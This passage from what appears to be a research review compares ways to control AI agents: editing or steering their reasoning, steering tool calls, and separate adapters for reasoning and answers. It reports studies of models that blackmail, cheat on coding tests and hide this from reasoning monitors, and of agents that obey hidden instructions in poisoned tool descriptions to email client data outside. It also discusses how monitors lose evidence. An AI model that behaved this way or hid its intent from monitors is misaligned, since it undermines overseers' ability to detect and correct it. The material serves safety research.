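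PAIR's scores separated good solutions from bad ones best in the late stages, when steering had the least effect. A control that acts early therefore relies on a weaker signal, while one that waits for a stronger signal may act too late to change much.

Steering also spoiled some correct answers. The full method corrected 38.7% of the wrong answers on GSM8K and ruined 3.3% of the right ones. On MATH-500 the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%, and on the logic puzzles they were 57.8% and 17.9%. Most of the puzzle answers had been right before steering, so the two effects nearly canceled out and accuracy rose by little more than a percentage point. A safety control with the logic-puzzle rates would prevent many bad emails but disrupt a sizable share of the legitimate ones.

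### From the reasoning to the action

Neither SafeThink nor PAIR involved tool calls. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on agents in *AgentBoundary*. The agent writes a short note, or "Thought", before each action. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to rewrite that note, after which the agent chooses its action again. The rewriter leaves sound notes unchanged, redirects those that lead toward a forbidden action and revises needless refusals. It needs no access to activations, so it also works with commercial models.

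The benchmark pairs tasks that sound risky but are authorized with tasks that sound routine but are forbidden. Across ten combinations of model and harness, rewriting the notes raised the completion rate for the authorized tasks and the blocking rate for the forbidden ones by an average of 18.2 and 5.4 percentage points, respectively. With GPT-5.5, completion rose from 28.7% to 57.8% and blocking stayed at 99.5%. However, GPT-5.5's safety score over the whole benchmark, which also includes openly harmful and plainly harmless tasks, fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, so the rewriting must have led to more unsafe calls in those other tasks.

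Yang, Mi and colleagues also ran GuardAgent, a system that writes a program to check tool calls. It blocked more forbidden actions than the rewriter did on two of four models and fewer on the other two, but agents using it completed less authorized work on all four, including only 18.2% with GPT-5.5. The clearest advantage of acting on the reasoning is that it can return an agent to a legitimate task it has decided not to do, which a check that blocks bad tool calls can't.

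*MCAIR* (2026) combines the two kinds of control. A risk score based on the agent's internal representations triggers a correction, which is delivered as text. The software prompts the agent to check its beliefs about the task against the evidence from its own run, and adds corrective information to the agent's memory. The software also limits the number of corrections so that the agent doesn't get stuck checking itself.

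The ability to change an agent's reasoning can do harm as well as good. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports experiments on a robot-control model that writes out its reasoning before the robot moves. When the instruction contained an error, inserting correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. When the instruction was correct, inserting the same kind of error into the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. An attacker who can write to an agent's reasoning gains much of the influence that the developer wanted.

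### Inserting text or resampling it

Developers can have the model rewrite a passage until an unwanted pattern disappears, instead of inserting a phrase of their own. Informal experiments on three reasoning models compared this with two kinds of insertion in five settings, including an agent with an opportunity for blackmail and coding tasks that invited cheating. One kind of insertion replaced a telltale phrase with a prepared sentence. The other added the same sentence at random points, on average once in every tenth of the reasoning. The rewriting method went back to before the telltale phrase and regenerated the text up to ten times.

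Random insertion generally worked best. Replacement matched it only on the cheating tasks, and resampling had little effect even when the software could resample repeatedly. The model tended to express the same plan in different words.

Putting the steering text in the prompt would be simpler, so the experimenters compared editing the reasoning with the best prompts they could find. For each setting, they wrote several versions of the text, tried each about five times and refined the best ones over a few rounds. Editing the reasoning still worked better than the best prompt. In one setting, though, where the aim was to make a model comply with harmful requests, they had to add a prompt as well, because without it the model refused so quickly that there was almost no reasoning to edit.

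Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found nearly the opposite. In scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or expose private information, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or other reasons to hold back. Sentences written by hand or taken from other reasoning had almost no effect. The effects were much larger when they sampled several continuations from the model itself and kept one that expressed the desired idea. For some ideas, this eliminated the behavior.

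The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Macar and colleagues resampled toward an idea, whereas the informal experiments resampled to avoid a phrase and accepted whatever replaced it. The random insertions also repeated their message throughout the reasoning, which may explain why they worked when single sentences did not.

SafeThink's results suggest when each method should work. If a fraction p of the model's possible next steps is acceptable, the chance of finding at least one in k samples is

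1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an attack has reduced p, the chance that a sampled step is acceptable, to 0.1%. Twenty samples then have only a 2% chance of including an acceptable step. If an inserted phrase raises p to 50%, two samples have a 75% chance. These values are invented, but Ghosal and colleagues observed the same pattern. Twenty samples failed to reach the safety threshold without the phrase, while as few as two reached it with the phrase. Resampling works well only when the model is already fairly likely to produce the right idea, and an insertion can make that more likely.

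Macar and colleagues also found that statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether a model chose blackmail, while sentences in which it formed a plan had a larger effect. A filter that removed the most alarming statements could therefore make the reasoning look better without making the agent safer.

### Whether edited reasoning is still good evidence

The main objection to acting on the reasoning is that training a model to produce reasoning that looks good may remove evidence of bad behavior without removing the behavior. Reasoning often reveals what a model is about to do. OpenAI gave a monitor access to a coding agent's reasoning, actions and outputs, and the monitor was very successful at catching attempts to subvert the tests the code had to pass. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's warning that optimizing the reasoning directly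 "can cause a model to hide its intent". OpenAI advised developers not to put strong optimization pressure on the reasoning.

Editing at run time raises a similar worry. SafeThink discards the unsafe step, so the finished reasoning looks as if the model stopped and reconsidered on its own.

Defenders of run-time edits can reply that, unlike training, an edit does not change the model's weights. Training makes reasoning that a grader scores highly more likely in every later conversation, but a SafeThink correction does not carry over to the next one. If the harness also logs the discarded step, its score and the inserted phrase, reviewers lose nothing and can use the log to find the passages most worth reading.

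This is a good reply as long as the edited transcripts stay out of training, which is hard to guarantee. Redwood Research, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. If those outputs included corrected reasoning, the new model could learn to write the corrected version by itself, and the edits would then act as training pressure.

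Companies have also exposed reasoning to graders by accident. According to the same review, graders could see the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for three Claude models and 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's follow-up tests removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had, but the tests could still have missed a rare change, such as a model no longer mentioning misaligned goals. Redwood Research points out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic's risk report relied little on readable reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority.

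SafeThink also selects reasoning without changing any weights. It discards the steps that its safety model scores as unsafe, so most of the remaining steps are ones this model scored as safe, including any harmful ones it missed. The same model therefore can't independently check the result. A developer would need a different monitor, or one that also reads the discarded steps.

Edits could do further damage if models noticed them and became more guarded. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models reasoning that was sometimes altered and asked whether anyone had changed it. The models usually did only modestly better than chance when warned that this might have happened, and no better than chance without the warning. They did much better with irrelevant insertions. When told that someone had added a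 step, they located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions. A stock phrase like SafeThink's might stand out in the same way, and commercial models, which the study could not include, may be better at noticing edits.

For now, models seem unlikely to react strategically to most edits. They are also unlikely to mention the edits, so reviewers have to rely on the log. The log matters even more for steering, which leaves no inserted phrase to find. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) reports that a model can write coherent reasoning that never reveals a change to its activations. A useful log would record the steering vector, its strength and the tokens it was applied to, as well as the text.

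Reasoning can become less informative even when developers leave it alone. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found that it can become obscure without any optimization pressure on it, and training on answers alone can alter it too. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) suggests that developers may be able to train models to keep their reasoning informative, though it is unclear how much of the gain remains after further training. A developer who gives up early corrections to protect the evidence might therefore lose it anyway. It would be more useful to measure how much the corrections weaken monitoring, by running the same monitor on the same tasks with and without them and comparing the share of harmful actions it catches.

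## The case for acting at the tool call

A developer who wants to preserve the reasoning as evidence can leave it alone and intervene at the tool call. The agent also affects the outside world through tool calls. A plan to email the Harlow file to a stranger does no harm until the harness runs the email tool, and after that nobody can take the email back.

Each call involves three decisions. The model first chooses whether to call a tool or write to the user, for example to ask which client they mean. If it calls a tool, it chooses which one and then fills in the arguments, such as the recipient's address. The first decision is the easiest to study, because many models open every call with the same special token. The probability of that token shows how likely the model is to make a call, and researchers can change it by steering the activations at the preceding token.

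### Calling as the default

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, first decides whether to call a tool or reply in text. Changing one verb could flip the decision. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They collected 500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the verb and produced this flip, then patched activations from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt. In early layers, patching at the verb restored the tool call. By layer 24, patching at the last token of the prompt restored it in every held-out pair.

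They averaged the difference at that point ("write" minus "discuss") over 300 pairs to get the tool-call vector. On the other 200 pairs, adding the vector to "discuss" prompts raised the tool-call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from "write" prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. After they adjusted its length, the same vector switched calls on and off in every test pair for web search, database queries and email. It was weaker in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. Adding it there produced a call at 70% of the points where the model would have written text, but subtracting it stopped only 37% of the calls, which is the more important figure for a safety control.

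Gong and colleagues then looked for the source of the tendency to call. An agent's prompt contains a scaffold, which here had three parts: instructions about the model's role, descriptions of the tools, and a template showing how to format a call. They removed parts of it and measured the average probability that the model would open a call:

| Scaffold | Neutral request | Request to analyze or discuss |
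|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 85% | 0.4% |
| Without the tool descriptions | 95% | 41% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |
| Without the format template | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The template alone made a tool call nearly certain, and the tool descriptions made the model more responsive to the wording of the request. The tendency depended on having a task, since the model made no calls in response to empty messages or unrelated questions.

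Words such as "discuss" seem to suppress this default. Gong and colleagues split the output of four layers into 655,360 features and found that the features more active on "discuss" prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as those more active on "write" prompts. Switching off the five strongest suppressing features made the model call a tool on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts, with the wording unchanged. They found the same imbalance in seven models. In one of these, Granite-3.3-8B, the vector transferred poorly to new kinds of tool.

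On this account, an agent can make a harmful call without any special impulse to do so. The Harlow request contains nothing that would activate the suppressors, so the agent will send an email unless something else stops it.

### Correcting the bias toward calling

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured a similar default in six other models and tried to cancel it. Their main benchmark includes requests that lack a necessary detail, so the model should ask the user for it before calling a tool. Qwen3.5-9B was right on 96% of the requests that needed a call but only 38% of those that did not.

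They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of many features with only a few active at once. Some features were more active before calls and others before questions to the user. With m for the average activity of the first group minus that of the second, they fitted

P(call) = σ(β·m + β₀)

where σ turns any number into a probability. If the balance of features settled the decision, β₀ would be 0 and the model would be undecided at m = 0. In Qwen3.5-4B the probability of a call at m = 0 was 89%, and the model was undecided only at m = −0.53. The correction shifts m by −β₀/β, which is also −0.53 here, so the measured bias sets the dose. Shi and colleagues convert this shift into a steering vector and add it at every token the model generates:

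| Model | Correct when a call is needed | Correct when no call is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0% → 91.8% | 37.8% → 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% → 91.7% | 37.6% → 54.6% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 91.7% → 86.7% | 34.7% → 45.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 92.0% → 89.9% | 41.7% → 45.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.2% → 99.2% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 98.6% → 89.8% | 2.3% → 9.4% |

The method failed on the two Gemma models, whose features barely distinguished needed calls from needless ones. On the other models, it had milder side effects than a prompt. Telling Ministral-3-8B to ask before acting when details were missing raised its accuracy on the no-call requests by 45 points but lowered it by 56 points on the others. Except on Gemma-3-1B, steering also left the content of the calls that models still made almost unchanged. On a second benchmark, the same vectors raised the average accuracy of the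 Qwen and Ministral models from 78% to 84%.

A side experiment by Shi and colleagues supports acting through the reasoning instead. When they switched on Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning, with no steering, its accuracy on no-call requests rose from 36% to 59%, while its accuracy on the others fell by less than a point. That is a larger gain than the correction achieved, with a smaller loss on the other requests. The bias toward calling remained, with a 93% probability of a call at m = 0. Reasoning had instead strengthened the features that signal missing information, so adding the correction might still help.

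### A dial for the call rate

The correction targets one setting, whereas Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, let the developer choose any setting. They ranked a few thousand questions by the probability that the model would start a tool call, subtracted the average activation of the bottom tenth from that of the top tenth, and added the resulting vector at every token position in one layer.

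Without steering, the five tested models called tools on 7% to 83% of questions. A dose of −2 reduced every model to 0%, and a dose of +2 raised four of them to 100% and Qwen3-4B to 82%. The extra calls were often useful. On questions about obscure facts, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 29% to 56% when steering made it search the web about once per question. The steering vector also worked on tools that weren't used to build it, including an email tool.

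Qwen3-4B's choice of tool changed little. Under a dose of +2, all its calls on trivia questions still went to the search tool, and 99% of its calls on arithmetic went to the calculator. Whether to call a tool and which tool to call are therefore at least partly separate decisions inside the model. At high doses, some models invented tool names.

Ablating the tool-use direction in Gemma-4-E4B raised the call rate from 37% to 90%. The activations normally had a negative component along the direction, and ablation set it to zero, which moved them toward calling. A developer who ablated this direction to keep an agent from sending emails might well cause it to send more. Ablation also made the model less selective about when to search. Before ablation, it searched on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 69% of those about familiar ones, and afterwards on 99% and 97%.

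### ASA: a probe that decides which way to steer

Steering by a fixed amount pushes the model the same way on every request, whether or not the request needs a tool. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead used a probe to set the direction of the steering. They had first found that a probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, could identify almost perfectly which requests needed a tool, yet the model called one for only 11% of those requests.

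ASA, short for Activation Steering Adapter, acts once, at the last token of the prompt:

h′ = h + g(p)·a·(v_domain + b·v_global)

g(p) = +1 if p > τ, −1 if p < 1 − τ, and 0 otherwise

Here p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the request needs a tool, and τ is a threshold above 0.5. A small classifier first assigns the request to a domain (code, mathematics, search or translation), which determines v_domain and the probe. All domains share the vector v_global, and b sets its weight. With τ at 0.6, the method adds the combined vector when p is 0.9, subtracts it when p is 0.1, and leaves the activation unchanged when p is 0.5.

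With ASA, the model made 35% of needed calls, up from 11%, and made needless calls on 5% of other requests, down from 15%. The F1 score, which combines the share of needed calls that were made with the share of calls made that were needed, rose from 0.18 to 0.50. When Wang and colleagues removed the gate and always added the vector, the model made needless calls on 50% of other requests. Even with the gate, ASA missed almost two thirds of the needed calls, and the share of calls that named an appropriate tool fell from 96% to 74%.

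This design would be the easiest to adapt for safety of the methods that set call rates. A developer could train the probe on harmful and harmless calls instead, and subtract the vector when the probe classifies a call as harmful. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the same mechanism to suppress calls that matter for safety, such as one that alerts a human.

### Steering at a single heading

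Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, come closest to a control that acts only at the call. Their prompt makes the model begin each step with the marker "###" and a label such as Reasoning, Code, Search, AskUser or Final Response. They build a vector for each tool k from the activations at the marker:

v_k = mean of h at Reasoning headings − mean of h at headings for tool k

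During generation, they add this vector only at the "###" tokens, so the mask m(t) is 0 everywhere else. The marker comes before the label, so the vector is already active when the model chooses between reasoning and a tool. A mask that turns on only after the harness recognizes a call would be too late to affect that choice.

They tested five models on three sets of tasks, each with its own tool. The table shows two of the models, with the score out of 100:

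| Task and tool | Llama-3.1-8B, calls per task | Llama-3.1-8B, score | Mistral-Small, calls per task | Mistral-Small, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, run code | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0 → 48.3 | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0 → 65.4 |
| Current facts, search | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56.0 → 45.0 | 1.73 → 1.48 | 62.0 → 49.0 |
| Vague requests, ask the user | 3.77 → 1.32 | 70.2 → 55.2 | 2.52 → 1.81 | 78.2 → 69.4 |

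Llama did not need most of its tool calls in mathematics. The last row is more worrying, because a careful agent should ask the user when it is unsure which client the request means. A developer could try to suppress the email tool and leave AskUser alone, but the vectors for different tools point in partly similar directions (their cosines range from 0.32 to 0.64), so suppressing one tool may weaken others.

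The vector did more than block a particular word. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, it still removed 64% of the calls when the model wrote its actions in JSON instead of under headings. But a vector built from JSON actions removed only 15.5% of the calls under headings, so a developer who changes the call format should measure the vector's effect again.

Chen and colleagues also found that the best direction for detecting a decision can be a poor one for changing it. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe separated Code headings from Reasoning headings almost perfectly. But the model still made 1.24 calls per mathematics problem when steered along the probe's direction, compared with 0.24 when steered along the difference of averages.

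The vector may have worked even without being restricted to headings. The same group's method for adjusting the call rate acts at every position and controls calls at least as strongly, though on other models and tasks. A direct test would be to apply the same vector to the same model, first only at headings and then at every position, and measure both the effect on calls and the damage to the rest of the text.

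### Which tool, and with which arguments

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the second decision in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over two or three example requests to get one vector. To move the model from a search tool to an email tool, they steered along the email vector minus the search vector.

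Researchers tried to steer the call from each tool on a list of 15 invented tools to each of the others, for a total of 210 ordered pairs. Across eight models, the steered call named the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, compared with 0% to 1% without steering. On real tools and newly worded requests, the rate was 31% to 53%. With 150 tools on the list, it was 20% to 25% in the three models tested.

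Many of the failures happened because Wu and colleagues steered once, at the last layer, so they could change only the first token of the tool's name. Four of their tools had names beginning with "get", such as get_weather and get_news, and steering never switched a call from one of these to another. An agent with tools called send_draft and send_email would probably have the same problem.

Steering at the last layer also did no better than forcing the first token of the target tool's name. But in the middle layers of the three models examined closely, the tool vectors switched more calls than a vector that only made the name more likely. The tool vectors therefore seem to capture part of the choice of tool itself, before the model selects a word.

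Attempts to steer the third decision, the value of an argument, failed. After a successful switch, some models filled in arguments that suited the new tool, but they did much the same when the experimenters simply supplied the new tool's name. In the Harlow task, the argument's value is the decision that matters most, because the right and wrong emails use the same tool and differ only in the address.

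Wu and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could warn of a wrong choice. If a request lies almost equally close to two tool vectors, the model might be about to pick the wrong one. This signal ranked wrong calls above correct ones 74% to 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. Most of that success came from how errors were distributed in the benchmark, since nearly all of them fell on certain tool lists. Within those lists the figure was only 51% to 63%. Replacing the most doubtful calls with the tool whose vector was closest lowered accuracy in every model.

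### Poisoned tool descriptions

One of these experiments, *MCPTox* (2025), tested safety. It is a benchmark of tool-poisoning attacks on real-world tool servers. In these attacks, someone hides an instruction in a tool's description, which the agent reads as part of its prompt. For example, the description of a file-search tool might include an instruction to also send every email about a client to an outside address. Agents rarely refused the poisoned instructions, even when the attack failed. They were most vulnerable to attacks that subtly changed the parameters of an action. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3 models raised the average attack success rate by 27.8%.

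*Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* tests three kinds of steering on this benchmark, using Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. The first adds a difference between average activations, the second adds a vector built from sparse features, and the third uses a network that produces a new vector for each input. The two fixed vectors could substantially change the model's resistance to attack. The third method could produce stronger defenses but was easily disrupted when the steering was too strong.

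The outputs showed that the fixed vectors did more than make the model refuse more often. The difference of averages often worked by making the hidden instruction less prominent to the model, so it carried on with the user's task. The sparse-feature vector often worked by breaking loops in which the reasoning kept reinforcing itself.

The second finding complicates the case for acting at the tool call. A vector that breaks up loops in the reasoning has to be active while the model reasons, so a mask that covered only the call would lose this benefit. The first finding raises a different concern, which is that a vector that makes one instruction less prominent might do the same to legitimate instructions in a tool's description, such as a warning not to send files outside the company. A developer would have to check for this on harmless tasks, since the share of blocked attacks would not show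 it.

### Fewer calls and safer calls

Apart from the poisoning experiment and Wu and colleagues' work on tool choice, these methods control how *often* a model calls tools. That helps save money and avoid needless actions, but it is a poor way to prevent harmful calls. A vector that lowers the call rate discourages the right email as much as the wrong one. To distinguish them, researchers would need a vector or probe built from harmful and harmless calls to the same tool. The refusal direction from chat is an obvious candidate, because it separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

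Most of the experiments also left out reasoning, the phase that competes with the tool call as a place to intervene. Gong and colleagues switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning. In their main tests, Wu and colleagues wrote the opening of the call for the model, so it could not reason first. Chen and colleagues had to bypass the reasoning in models that reason before acting, because they could not otherwise read the decision from the first token. Other researchers, however, have read the decision before the reasoning starts. When a model reasons first, the last token of the prompt may be thousands of tokens from the call, so a developer would have to move the intervention to the end of the reasoning and measure the vector again there.

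Ordinary software has an advantage over steering when checking a tool call's arguments. The harness receives the complete call before it runs and can compare the recipient's address with a list of approved clients without access to the model's activations. Steering is more valuable when such a list doesn't help, for instance when the address is correct but the attached file contains another client's data.

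## The case for separate controls on reasoning and answers

An agent's reasoning and its answers have different readers and serve different purposes. At the accounting firm, a reviewer wants the reasoning to show why the agent picked a particular address for the Harlow file. The firm may also want the reasoning to leave out Harlow's bank details, which would otherwise stay in the logs. The answer has to be accurate and useful to the employee who asked. A single control may not meet all these needs, so some researchers build a separate control for each phase.

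### Staged Decoding

Reasoning models often obey an instruction in their answers but ignore it in their reasoning. A model told never to repeat a password may write it in its reasoning while reminding itself to keep it secret. Hiding the reasoning from users only partly helps, because an attacker can inject an instruction that makes the model copy its reasoning into the answer. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats these leaks as a failure to follow instructions.

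Their method, Staged Decoding, uses two LoRA adapters, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. A LoRA adapter keeps the model's original weights and adds a small correction to some of the weight matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)·B·A

W is an original matrix, B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and r is the dimension they share. The constant α sets the size of the correction. Puerto and colleagues used r = 8 and α = 16. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, A and B together hold about 66,000 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W. The model writes its reasoning with the first adapter. When it produces the end-of-thinking token, the software swaps in the second adapter, and the model writes its answer.

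For training data, they took DeepSeek-R1's solutions to school mathematics problems and had gpt-oss-120b rewrite the reasoning to follow a random instruction, such as to write it as a dialogue or in the voice of Master Yoda. None of these instructions concerned privacy, so any gain in privacy would have to come from a general ability to follow instructions. The smallest dataset had 1,000 examples with instructions about the reasoning. A second added 1,000 examples with instructions about the answer, and a third added 1,000 more with instructions about both, such as to reason in one language and answer in another.

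They trained 18 versions of the adapter for each of six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model they kept the version that best followed instructions in the reasoning and the one that did so best in the answer. The table shows how many instructions Qwen 3 8B followed on IFEval, a general test:

| Adapter in use | Followed in reasoning | Followed in answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 87.0% |
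| Reasoning adapter throughout | 76.3% | 47.5% |
| Answer adapter throughout | 38.0% | 84.7% |
| Staged Decoding | 76.3% | 86.2% |

The reasoning adapter nearly doubled the first figure but made the answers much worse, and switching to the answer adapter after the reasoning repaired them. Averaged over both phases and all six models, Staged Decoding improved instruction following by 6.7 points on IFEval and 10.7 points on a mathematical test. On Phi 4 14B, however, the share of instructions followed in answers fell from 92% to 66%. The same answer adapter had reached 90% when it also wrote the reasoning, so the quality of the answer depended partly on which adapter had produced the reasoning.

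Puerto and colleagues then tested privacy on PEEP, a set of real chatbot conversations containing names and other personal details that the model was told not to repeat. The privacy score is 100% minus the rate of leaks. The last column shows how often the models solved problems in the mathematical test:

| Model | Privacy of reasoning | Privacy of answers | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 19% → 42% | 51% → 44% | 28% → 15% |
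| Qwen 3 4B | 14% → 61% | 78% → 74% | 41% → 22% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20% → 54% | 85% → 77% | 41% → 23% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 18% → 86% | 95% → 90% | 45% → 28% |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 17% → 73% | 64% → 75% | 35% → 20% |
| Phi 4 14B | 0% → 72% | 97% → 82% | 41% → 26% |

The reasoning became much more private, but the answers of five models leaked more than before. The scores also exclude malformed outputs, and Qwen 3 8B left its reasoning empty in more than half of the conversations. On a second test, where models had to guard a secret and its password, overall privacy rose in five models, most in Qwen 3 14B (from 41% to 93%), but fell in Qwen 3 1.7B (from 42% to 23%).

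The largest drawback is the loss in mathematics. The answer adapter alone caused no such loss, while the reasoning adapter alone caused about as much as both together. The loss therefore arises in the reasoning, and a better answer adapter can't undo it. Puerto and colleagues attribute it to a known conflict between reasoning well and following instructions, made worse by their small training set. Usefulness suffered less on the privacy tests. Four of the six models became slightly or clearly better at releasing the secret to users who gave the right password, and ratings of the PEEP answers fell by at most 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

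Under an attack prompting the models to reveal their reasoning, Staged Decoding made answers clearly more private in three models but 14 points less private in Phi 4 14B. A simpler option for a firm that knows exactly which strings are secret is to have software replace them with placeholders after the model finishes reasoning and before it writes its answer. When Puerto and colleagues tested this method with a perfect list of secrets, every model got a higher privacy score than with Staged Decoding, but usefulness fell in 8 of 12 comparisons.

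Reasoning that leaves out private information can be less informative to a monitor. In one sample from Qwen 3 14B, Staged Decoding replaced a long paragraph about what the model could and could not reveal with three short sentences. If an agent's reasoning may not mention the recipient of the Harlow file, a reviewer cannot tell from it that the agent has confused two clients. Puerto and colleagues measured leaks and usefulness, but not how well a monitor could predict the model's behavior from the reasoning. A firm would need to measure that too before adopting such a control.

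### Vectors from the start and end of the reasoning

Steering vectors can also behave differently before and after the end-of-thinking token. In an informal experiment, a researcher trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to write useless reasoning and then give a correct answer. The researcher then computed two steering vectors by subtracting the original model's average activations from the retrained model's, one at the start of the reasoning and one just after the reasoning ended. Both vectors pointed from the original model toward the retrained one, so one might expect subtracting either to restore normal behavior.

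As expected, subtracting the first vector made the reasoning coherent again, and at a dose of about 1 it erased the effects of the retraining. Subtracting the second vector made the answer worse, because it began to resemble the useless reasoning. Adding the second vector made the output more like an attempt to answer the question, but it was still not coherent.

The researcher attributes this to the second vector's effect on how closely the answer follows the reasoning. A model that normally relies on its reasoning will give a bad answer if the reasoning is bad. If that is right, strengthening the link between reasoning and answer would make an agent safer when the reasoning is sound and more dangerous when the reasoning contains a mistaken plan.

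This is weak evidence for separate controls in ordinary agents. The steered text was often ungrammatical or repetitive, and the vectors had little effect on the original model. The retraining had also created an unusual combination of bad reasoning and good answers. Still, the two vectors were computed from the same pair of models with the same formula, so a developer can't assume that a vector measured in one phase will have the same meaning in the next.

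The same researcher ran a second experiment to try to make the reasoning more informative. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered questions that came with a misleading hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion. With a strong enough vector, the model either answered correctly or stated early in its reasoning that the hint had influenced it. The vector came from only about 50 examples of each kind, so it may have captured features of those particular questions.

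### Training the answer without changing the reasoning

Developers who train an agent to give better answers may want to leave its reasoning alone, so that it remains useful evidence. Hiding the reasoning from the grader is not enough. Suppose the model receives a prompt x, writes reasoning z and gives an answer o, and the grader assigns a reward R(o) to the answer alone. A standard reinforcement-learning update follows

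R(o)·[∇ log P(z | x) + ∇ log P(o | x, z)]

where ∇ gives the change in the weights that would make the text more likely. The first term reinforces the reasoning, even though the grader never saw it. If answers that don't mention cheating usually come after reasoning that doesn't mention it either, rewarding those answers teaches the model to leave cheating out of its reasoning too.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls this conditional spillover. It also describes parametric spillover, which happens because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. A developer can block conditional spillover by deleting the first term of the update, so that only the answer's tokens count. The second term still changes weights that the model uses when it reasons. In the *Roadmap*'s example, a model penalized for mentioning cheating in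 its answers may stop discussing it in its reasoning and continue to cheat. It remains unclear whether such indirect pressure could lead a model to develop a hidden code.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses separate updates for the two phases. One update, applied only to the reasoning tokens, rewards reasoning that helps to predict the model's own output. For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning and output, and the reward for pair i is

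r_i = (1/length of o_i) × [log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log(average over k of P(o_i | x, z_k))]

If a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the only other sample of reasoning, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If both samples of reasoning made the output equally likely, the reward would be 0. The other update applies only to the output tokens and discourages changes in what the model does after a given piece of reasoning, which makes it harder for the model to give old words new, private meanings.

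In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model had learned to cheat on coding problems and hide it. Before the new training, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the other solutions. Afterwards, it caught 37.4% and wrongly flagged 3.9%. When the training didn't limit changes to the output, the monitor caught 54.5% but wrongly flagged 20.1%, and the model solved fewer problems honestly. The limit was therefore important even though the training aimed to improve the reasoning. This comparison removed the limit, so it doesn't show how much the method gained from applying the two updates to different tokens.

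Graders can be separated as well. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses two calls to a judge model. One receives the reasoning without the final answer, and the other receives the answer without the reasoning or the first call's verdict. Training then rewards the model based on how the two judgments compare. A correctly detected misbehavior scores 4 points, a false alarm or a miss loses 2, and a correct all-clear scores 0. The separation stops one judge from copying the other, but the reward still depends on both the reasoning and the answer. It is also higher for misbehaving openly than for behaving well, so a developer would need another reward for good behavior.

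Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning is hard in practice. Besides the error that exposed the reasoning of three Claude models to graders, Redwood Research lists a smaller technical error late in Opus 4.6's training and a miscommunication that affected Opus 4.

Supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples, can also target selected parts of each example. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) used examples containing reasoning, a safety self-check and an answer. Training only on the self-check and the answer gave better safety results than training on the full text.

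A model could use one adapter while reasoning and another while answering. If training on answers updated only the answer adapter, and the model never used that adapter while reasoning, the update could not change the reasoning through shared weights. Puerto and colleagues did not test this. They trained each adapter on examples that contained both reasoning and answers, and they chose adapters by performance, not by which tokens had trained them.

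### The costs of separate controls

A separate control for each phase works only if the software detects the boundary between phases. Staged Decoding loads its second adapter when the end-of-thinking token appears, so the adapter never loads if the model doesn't produce that token. Some models fail to complete their reasoning with a proper answer. When Puerto and colleagues compressed a Phi 4 reasoning model to 4-bit precision, 119 of 1,000 responses were malformed, compared with 35 at 16-bit precision.

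An agent also switches between reasoning, tool calls and answers many times. One adapter swap took 13.4 milliseconds in a controlled test, so 200 swaps in a long task would add less than three seconds. But the software may also have to either recompute the cached results from the previous adapter, which adds a delay that grows with the length of the conversation, or keep them and have the new adapter work with values the old one produced.

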